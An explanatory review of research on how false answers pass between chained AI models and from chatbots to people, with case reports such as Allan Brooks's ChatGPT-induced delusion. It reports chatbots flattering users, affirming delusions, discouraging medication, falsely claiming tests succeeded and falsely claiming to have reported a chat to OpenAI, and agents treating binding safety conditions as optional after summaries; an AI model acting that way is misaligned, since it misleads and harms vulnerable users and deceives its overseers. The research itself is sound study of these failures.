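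Two annotators read 60 step-by-step explanations in which a receiving model had given up a right answer. They agreed in almost every case that the model had cited the relevant evidence and then followed the other model anyway. A person who skims such an explanation may find its accurate references reassuring even though the conclusion is wrong.

When the second model had its own evidence, seeing the first model's message changed its accuracy by an average of −0.6 percentage points (95% range −4.1 to +3.3), because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Even a first-model draft with a wrong conclusion sometimes helped on questions that the second model couldn't solve alone, usually because the right answer appeared somewhere in the reasoning.

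### What restores the right answer

Receiving models gave up right answers at about the same rate whether the researchers presented the message as a teammate's work, as "unverified tool output" or without any source. Explicitly telling the models to give priority to the evidence didn't help either.

Even when the second model answered first, it still dropped right answers once it saw the wrong message. But Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found that an earlier answer can protect a model substantially if the full reasoning stays in the conversation. Ni tested one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. When a short note named a wrong option, the model gave up 28% of its correct answers, compared with 2% when the conversation also contained its earlier reasoning and answer. When the note made a persuasive false argument, including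 the earlier reasoning reduced the losses from 40% to 21%.

The same reasoning also made wrong answers harder to correct. A short note naming the right option corrected 80% of the model's mistakes when the model could not see its earlier work, and 23% when it could. Adding a sound explanation to the note raised the 23% to 71%.

The two studies used different models and messages, so it isn't clear why answering first helped in one and not in the other. Answering first may help only if the model has its worked reasoning as well as its answer, since Ni found that the bare answer gave less protection against an argument. Answering first may also make a model harder to correct, as well as harder to mislead.

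Gong and colleagues had the most success when they told the second model where the error was. A general warning produced smaller gains, and pointing to the wrong place produced none. Experiments on people have found a similar advantage for specific corrections. But Gong and colleagues already knew the right answers, and a real system would have to find the error before it could point to it.

Deleting the message has the same problem. When the message was wrong, deleting it raised accuracy by 10.9 points on the database tasks but only 1.7 points on one set of questions that required facts from several documents. When the message was right, deleting it cost 21 to 25 points. A filter that deletes suspicious messages is therefore worthwhile only if enough of the messages it deletes are really wrong:

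*break-even share = loss from deleting a right message ÷ (that loss + gain from deleting a wrong one)*

For the database tasks, this is 20.7 ÷ (20.7 + 10.9), or about 66%. For the other set, it is 25.4 ÷ (25.4 + 1.7), or about 94%. The first model was wrong on 61% of the database tasks and 13% of the other questions, so the filter has to be more accurate on the set with fewer errors.

When the first model was wrong, deleting its message and also giving the question to a different receiving model raised accuracy by a further 11 to 24 points. Capability explained most of the differences between replacement models, though using a different model also seemed to help a little.

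### Influence that fades along a chain

Errors can shrink as they pass from one model to the next. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, three models judged 32 real political cases in sequence, none of which had an agreed right answer. All three had the same official evidence, and the second and third also read the previous model's verdict and explanation. The researchers had shifted the first model's judgment in one direction. By the third model, the shift was 54% smaller but still measurable.

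The later models moved back toward the judgment they would have reached from the evidence alone, which was not necessarily neutral. They corrected more when the verdict they received was further from their own. The earlier model's influence fell to about a fifth of its usual size when the researchers passed on only the verdict and a confidence rating, and to about two thirds when they passed on the explanation without the rating.

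This result looks more hopeful than that of Gong and colleagues, but the two are compatible because one study counts wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, after a single handoff, while the other averages how far judgments have moved on a scale. Suppose the same error enters ten chains, and five of the receiving models return to their own judgment while the other five copy the error. The average error is then halved, but five people still receive the full error.

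In 366 handoffs in the political chains, a model received a verdict that differed from the one it would have reached alone, and in 58% of these it passed the verdict on unchanged. Models copied less often from a different model (53% of handoffs) than from another copy of themselves (76%), but copies of the same model would often agree anyway. A chain of different models might lose an error sooner, but relying on that would be risky for a factual question, where an answer can't be partly wrong.

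### What a handoff should contain

If most of the influence comes from explanations, passing on less text might reduce it, but a short summary can also leave out information that would let the next system catch a mistake.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested such a chain with 100 invented research questions. In one, several web pages say that a town called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all of them trace back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. When asked directly about the sourcing, GPT-4o flagged 97 of the 100 claims as weakly sourced. The researchers then had it summarize the pages and answer each question from the summary alone, and it presented 76 of the claims as established. When they attached its own sourcing label to the summary, that number fell to 3.

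The table gives the results for four OpenAI models, out of 100 weakly sourced claims. In the last column, the label came from Claude Opus, a stronger model that had flagged all 100.

| Model | Flagged as weak when asked | Called established, from its summary | Called established, with its own label added | Called established, with Claude Opus's label added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
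| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

With correct labels, the four models also accepted all 96 claims that had good independent sources, so the labels did not make them cautious about everything. A label in plain English worked as well as one in a structured data format.

But the models followed the labels whether or not the labels were right. When Jiao and colleagues used a weak model that mislabeled 41 of the claims as well sourced, the answering models called nearly all of those claims established. The answers therefore depend on the accuracy of whichever system writes the labels. That may still be an improvement, because checking one label is easier than checking every later answer. The tests involved only one claim per handoff, while a real case file might contain hundreds.

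Summaries can also weaken instructions. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied safety conditions that an AI agent had to meet before acting. Several kinds of handoff, including compressed summaries, turned a binding condition into a caveat that the next agent could mention and then ignore. When the researchers passed on the recorded conditions directly, all of them stayed binding. A handoff could weaken a correction in the same way, turning "This figure is wrong, do not use it" into "some doubt exists about this figure", but the experiments did not test corrections.

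Mentioning a false claim without endorsing it can keep it in circulation too. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate reports. In some runs, the articles became source material for the next round, while other runs used outside reports instead. By the final round, the share of articles containing complete false claims was 7.29 percentage points higher when earlier articles had been reused, although explicit endorsement of those claims was 8.33 points lower.

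Deleting those details from the earlier articles made little difference to later errors, probably because most of the outside reports still repeated the false version. Removing an error from one document may achieve little while other copies remain in use.

All this favors passing on the original evidence with any conclusion, which may reduce the influence of framing as well as of false statements. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, gave four Chinese models different headlines for the same events. Emotional wording raised the models' ratings of how severe an event was, and supplying the full article removed 54% to 80% of that effect. Passing on everything each time is impractical when records are long. The design in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) passes on current conclusions with selected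 evidence, and retrieves the earlier evidence for a conclusion if that conclusion later turns out to be wrong.

### Withdrawn evidence, in models and in people

A correction often removes one reason for a belief without settling whether the belief is true. A model that has the evidence must then also work out what still follows from the part that remains. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how ten fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle this.

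In their simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, A had 7 points, B had 9 and C had 5, and B had priority, so the answer was B. When the researchers withdrew B's priority, the answer was still B, because B had the highest score. In other versions, another candidate had the highest score, so the answer should have changed.

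All the models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They seemed to treat losing one reason for a conclusion as grounds for abandoning it. Writing out brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped by only about 3 points on average across four kinds of task. Extra training helped more, but mainly on the kind of task the model had practiced. The models showed the same weakness on two sets of logic problems, but not on a test of keeping track of events.

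A model like this could therefore overcorrect. If it were told that one source for a true claim was unreliable, it might tell the user that the claim was false, even if its context still contained good sources for the claim.

Models can also fail to take back their own mistakes. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that three small models could recognize as wrong when asked about the facts separately. When the models continued writing after such an answer, they took it back about a quarter of the time at best, and in some tests less than 3% of the time. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, reconsider far more often. A user of the older, non-reasoning models might have got the correction by asking a fresh question, but would rarely have received it unprompted.

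These results don't tell us how people respond to corrections. In the debriefing experiments, people kept a conclusion after losing all the evidence for it, whereas the models that Park and colleagues tested often dropped a conclusion that still had support. Researchers can also delete a message from a model's input, and the model will then answer as if the message had never been there. They can't erase a person's memory of what they read, so tests on models can't show how long a person's belief stays corrected.

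Few studies compare people with models directly, and those are small. Zhou and Zhang asked 20 people to rate some of the headlines they had given the models. A negative verb raised people's ratings of how misleading a headline was by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and raised the models' ratings by 0.33 to 1.06 points. The researchers say the sample is too small to show that people and models respond alike. None of the chain experiments measured the beliefs of a person who read the final answer, so they show what error would reach a reader but not how much of it the reader would believe.

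### When the user carries the belief

A person misled by one chatbot may never show its answer to another. Suppose a chatbot gives a user the false answer that a certain vitamin cures migraines, and the user then asks a second chatbot what dose to take. The second chatbot receives only a question about doses, so it can correct the belief only if it detects the false assumption and points it out.

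*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models challenge false assumptions, though the assumptions did not come from an AI. The researchers turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries. Some were neutral, some hinted at a belief, and the most forceful demanded an article with evidence for the claim. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba that were available in December 2025. Even with reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the query was most forceful. Some failures on the most forceful queries may have come from following instructions, since the user had asked for a one-sided article.

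The researchers also read 240 of the failures by two open-weight models. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning before supporting the false claim.

In real questions, assumptions are often mixed in with personal details. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In each one, the clinician had corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. Models often noticed the problem but answered the question anyway. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who took insulin asked how to get a splinter out of her red, injured toe, when she needed to see a doctor immediately. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to approach it. A reply like this contains a correction, but the user can easily follow the instructions and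 ignore the warning.

Whether a second chatbot corrects an error can depend heavily on which one a person asks. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports a test with 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Across 88 model configurations, the share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and several families of models did worse with it. Newer models have since replaced the ones at the top, and a model that spots nonsense may still miss a plausible falsehood.

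Users also tend to come back to a belief. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested how models that answer questions about images respond when false assumptions recur over several turns of a conversation. Some models kept correcting the assumptions at a steady rate, while others corrected them noticeably less often after the first time.

Stating the belief openly instead of building it into a question may help. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when users say they believe something false, models often check the claim, even when the user only wanted the belief noted. No study here compares the two phrasings for the same belief, so this is a guess.

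How users describe a claim's source could also matter. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it was presented only as the user's belief. Official results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive, and for most of the models, a user's report that a tool had given the answer was nearly as persuasive. Telling a second chatbot that another AI looked the answer up might therefore make the error harder to correct, although the researchers did not test this wording.

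The models followed the user's false claim about as often when they were told that only an independent grader would see the answer, so they did not seem to be flattering the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to any information in the conversation, and that deference to users is one case of this.

In a further test, half of the added claims were true and corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's claim 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When a reliable source made the claim, the rates were 98% and 27%. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered both kinds of agreement. A second system that resists a user's false belief may therefore also resist a genuine correction from the user.

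## Case reports and records of deployed systems

Some people have taken a false belief from one AI system and were later corrected by another. The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He gave up the idea about three weeks later, after asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, about it.

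### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

In August 2025, reporters at The New York Times analyzed Brooks's chat history in an article that DT Next also ran, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks had asked ChatGPT to explain pi, and the conversation turned to his idea that numbers might change over time, which ChatGPT called revolutionary. It later told him that the resulting theory could break the encryption that protects payments, and that tests had succeeded when they had not.

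Brooks spent about 300 hours in these conversations and asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real. Kidd and Birhane expected people to stop looking for answers once a chatbot had resolved their uncertainty. Brooks kept looking, but he mostly asked the system that had misled him, and it reassured him every time.

Brooks's older brother also tried to correct him. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces the exchange on May 19 in which Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was experiencing mania. ChatGPT replied that his brother hadn't seen how methodically Brooks had worked, and that Brooks was neither manic nor delusional. Brooks could go back to ChatGPT and ask it to answer the correction, whereas in the experiments by Costello and colleagues the misleading chatbot was gone by the time the correction came.

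In *Man vs. Machine*, a Toronto Life article, Milton (2026) reports that Brooks consulted Gemini twice. The first time, Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". Gemini neither said the theory was right nor challenged it. ChatGPT agreed with the praise, and Brooks briefly felt better.

By May 24, he had written to security agencies about the encryption threat and to dozens of researchers about a supposed message from aliens. Almost nobody had answered, which gave him more reason for doubt. When he asked ChatGPT again whether it could all be a hallucination, it replied, "The work is sound."

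Brooks then opened a new chat with Gemini. He had realized that his earlier questions were leading, so he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini answered that the chance of it being real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". It added that a language model can produce convincing but false narratives, which gave Brooks another explanation for everything he had seen. For the next half hour he passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was real.

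This correction had most of the features that helped in experiments. It offered an alternative explanation, rebutted the claims one by one, and ended with a retraction from the source of the misinformation. It also reached someone who already had serious doubts. We can't tell from this case which of these mattered, or whether Brooks would have given up the theory anyway after a few more weeks without a reply from the experts.

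The New York Times attributes Gemini's success to receiving the whole story in a single message instead of helping to build it up over weeks. To test how other chatbots would have responded, the reporters gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had them write the next reply. Both models encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started.

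But these models were only continuing a conversation, whereas Costello and colleagues told their correcting chatbot to rebut one. Gemini's earlier praise suggests that both the fresh start and the wording of Brooks's question mattered.

### What remained after the correction

Brooks has since campaigned for AI safety measures, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he came to believe the theory again. Other effects lasted much longer than the belief. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he describes shame, embarrassment and suicidal thoughts after he stopped believing the theory. He started therapy in July 2025, and his lawsuit alleges damage to his finances, career and reputation.

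A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat for The New York Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. If the psychiatrist is right, Brooks's case may have little bearing on people who merely get a wrong answer from a chatbot.

When ChatGPT retracted its earlier claims, it also falsely told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI and that a person was reviewing it. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats. Adler knew that ChatGPT couldn't make such a report, and OpenAI confirmed this, as Milton recounts. Brooks had complained to OpenAI himself, so he didn't depend on ChatGPT to report the problem. ChatGPT also wrote him long explanations of how and why it had misled him, but a chatbot's explanations of its own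 behavior need checking like anything else it writes.

### People who rejected a correction

Brooks helped found a support group, the Human Line, and some other members held on to their beliefs through stronger challenges than he had faced. Joe Alary, from the Toronto area, believed that he and his chatbot were close to a grand unified theory of physics. Milton reports that Alary's therapist called the police because he sounded manic, and he ended up in a psychiatric ward. He was prescribed mood stabilizers but refused them after the chatbot supported his doubts about them. He gave up the project only when programmers he had hired looked at his files and found meaningless blocks of pseudo-code.

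Tom Millar, who already had post-traumatic stress disorder, believed ChatGPT when it called him a visionary physicist. He kept the belief through arguments with his family and a stay in a psychiatric ward, and gave it up only after his wife left him.

A man who goes by his middle name, James, thought ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI. He changed his mind after he read about Brooks in The New York Times and recognized his own experience, according to Michigan Public. The article worked somewhat like the process debriefing in the suicide-note study, because it showed him how such a belief develops. No one had addressed his own belief, and his friends had had little chance to because they hadn't known how deeply he was involved.

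A second chatbot won't necessarily do what Gemini did for Brooks. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with a simulated delusional user. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Gemini and xAI's Grok encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model pushed back. Someone repeating Brooks's check with those versions might have done better starting with Gemini and then asking ChatGPT.

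### A clinician who learned from a model

People can also absorb a system's judgments when nobody intends the system to influence them. Kwong and colleagues described such a case in NEJM AI in January 2024, in a paper whose title Medical Xpress (2024) gives as *When the Model Trains You*. Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had developed a model that used ultrasound images to predict which children with hydronephrosis (kidney swelling) had an obstruction that needed surgery.

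The hospital tested the model in a silent trial, in which the model made predictions about real patients but doctors and nurses didn't use them. *The silent trial*, an earlier paper from the same team, reports that a separate group recorded the predictions between August and December 2020 and kept them from the clinical team.

Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who led the hydronephrosis clinic, also oversaw the model and found she could anticipate its answers. Over three years, the share of children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%, according to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. The researchers attributed the change to her repeated exposure to the model and called it *induced belief revision*. They think clinicians can pick up such intuitions from a model's predictions, or from collecting and labeling its data.

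The evidence for this explanation is weak. Vicente and Matute describe the case as a change in a group of clinicians, but the hospital's account is about one clinician, Rickard, who belonged to the team that studied her. The hospital says nothing else about her practice changed, but without a comparison clinic it is hard to rule out three more years of experience as the cause. The hospital considers the change an improvement. The lower scan rate alone doesn't prove that, because it doesn't show whether she missed any obstructions.

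A change like this makes the model harder to evaluate. The team counted a child as having an obstruction if the child eventually had surgery. If a clinician who has absorbed the model's pattern decides which children to investigate further, the model indirectly influences who has surgery, and its predictions may then look more accurate than they are.

A trial could also underestimate how much the model changes care. Suppose that openly using the model would lower the scan rate to 55% (an invented figure). The model would save 25 scans per 100 children compared with Rickard's original rate of 80%, but would seem to save only three compared with her later rate of 58%. Switching the model off wouldn't solve this, because her scan rate had changed while nobody was using the model's predictions in care. The team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one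 person provides most of the care.

The habit acquired in this case may have been good, but experiments on acquired bias show that people can pick up a model's errors in the same way.

### What conversation logs can count

Company logs cover far more people than case reports do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from between December 12 and 19, 2025. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used Claude models to rate each conversation so that nobody had to read users' private chats.

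One rating measured "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. This potential was severe in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. A separate rating covered signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying so or acting on it, which appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,100). The second figure also includes conversations whose potential was only moderate, so the two figures don't show that most of the severe conversations misled someone.

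Most often, Claude agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and the user built on that agreement. Claude seldom invented the false belief. Rebutting Claude's statements might therefore leave the user's original suspicion in place.

In Sharma and colleagues' summary of about 50 conversations in which people had adopted distorted beliefs, most users still held those beliefs and few expressed regret. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow a user from one to the next. Someone who learned the truth a week later would still count as a believer unless they mentioned it in the same chat, so the study can't show how often people later recover or what helps them.

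User ratings can't replace following up with people, because those who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those in which people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

The study also found signs that a second AI system can strengthen such beliefs. Some users who believed they were divine incarnations or had another cosmic identity cited replies from other companies' chatbots as further evidence. The logs contain only what these users chose to report about those chatbots, so they can't show whether any had disagreed.

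OpenAI's best-known estimate is that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. This estimate counts people instead of conversations, and it doesn't show whether a chatbot contributed to their condition. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warns that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. Sharma and colleagues did publish some unflattering results, along with the instructions they gave the rating models, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own logs.

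### Who is missing from the evidence

The New York Times found Brooks because he had posted on Reddit about his experience. Étienne Brisson, another founder of the Human Line, began by messaging about 25 people who had posted similar stories. Ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalizations. That proportion depends on who posts and who replies, so it can't be used to estimate the risk to ordinary users.

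The way these cases were selected could make corrections look either more or less effective than they are. News reports are unlikely to include people who asked a second chatbot, got a sensible answer and dropped the idea the same evening, which could make corrections look less effective. People who still believe the first chatbot are unlikely to join a support group for those it misled, and their absence could have the opposite effect. James, for example, would not have described himself as misled until he read the article.

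Even complete logs from one company would omit much of what happened to Brooks. OpenAI's records would show him suddenly raising strong counterarguments, but the conversation that produced them would be in Google's records. What his brother said in person would appear only as Brooks retold it to the chatbot.

### The record that would be needed

A more useful study would recruit people before a chatbot gives them a false answer. Participants would agree to share their conversations with every chatbot they use and answer short surveys about what they believe and where they heard it. When a chatbot gave one of them a false answer, the researchers would already know what that person had believed. They could then check whether the person had begun to doubt the answer before any correction arrived, and ask about the belief again weeks and months later.

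Delusions are too rare for a small study of this kind. At the rate on Claude.ai, if 10,000 people had 100 conversations each, someone would adopt a distorted belief in about 480 of those conversations, and many of the 480 could come from the same few people. Ordinary factual errors are presumably much more common, so a smaller group might be enough to study them.

The study would also need a comparison group. When a company discovers that its system has given many users the same wrong answer, it could notify them in random order over several days and survey everyone before the last notices went out. Comparing the beliefs of users who had and hadn't yet received the notice would show its immediate effect. Any error that could cause harm would have to be corrected at once.

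For a model like the one in Toronto, the hospital would need to record clinicians' own readings before they had any contact with it, and track who later saw its predictions. Clinicians would then read new cases without the model at regular intervals, including after the hospital stopped using it. The outcome used to judge the model would have to come from a test given to every child, whatever the clinician or model had predicted.
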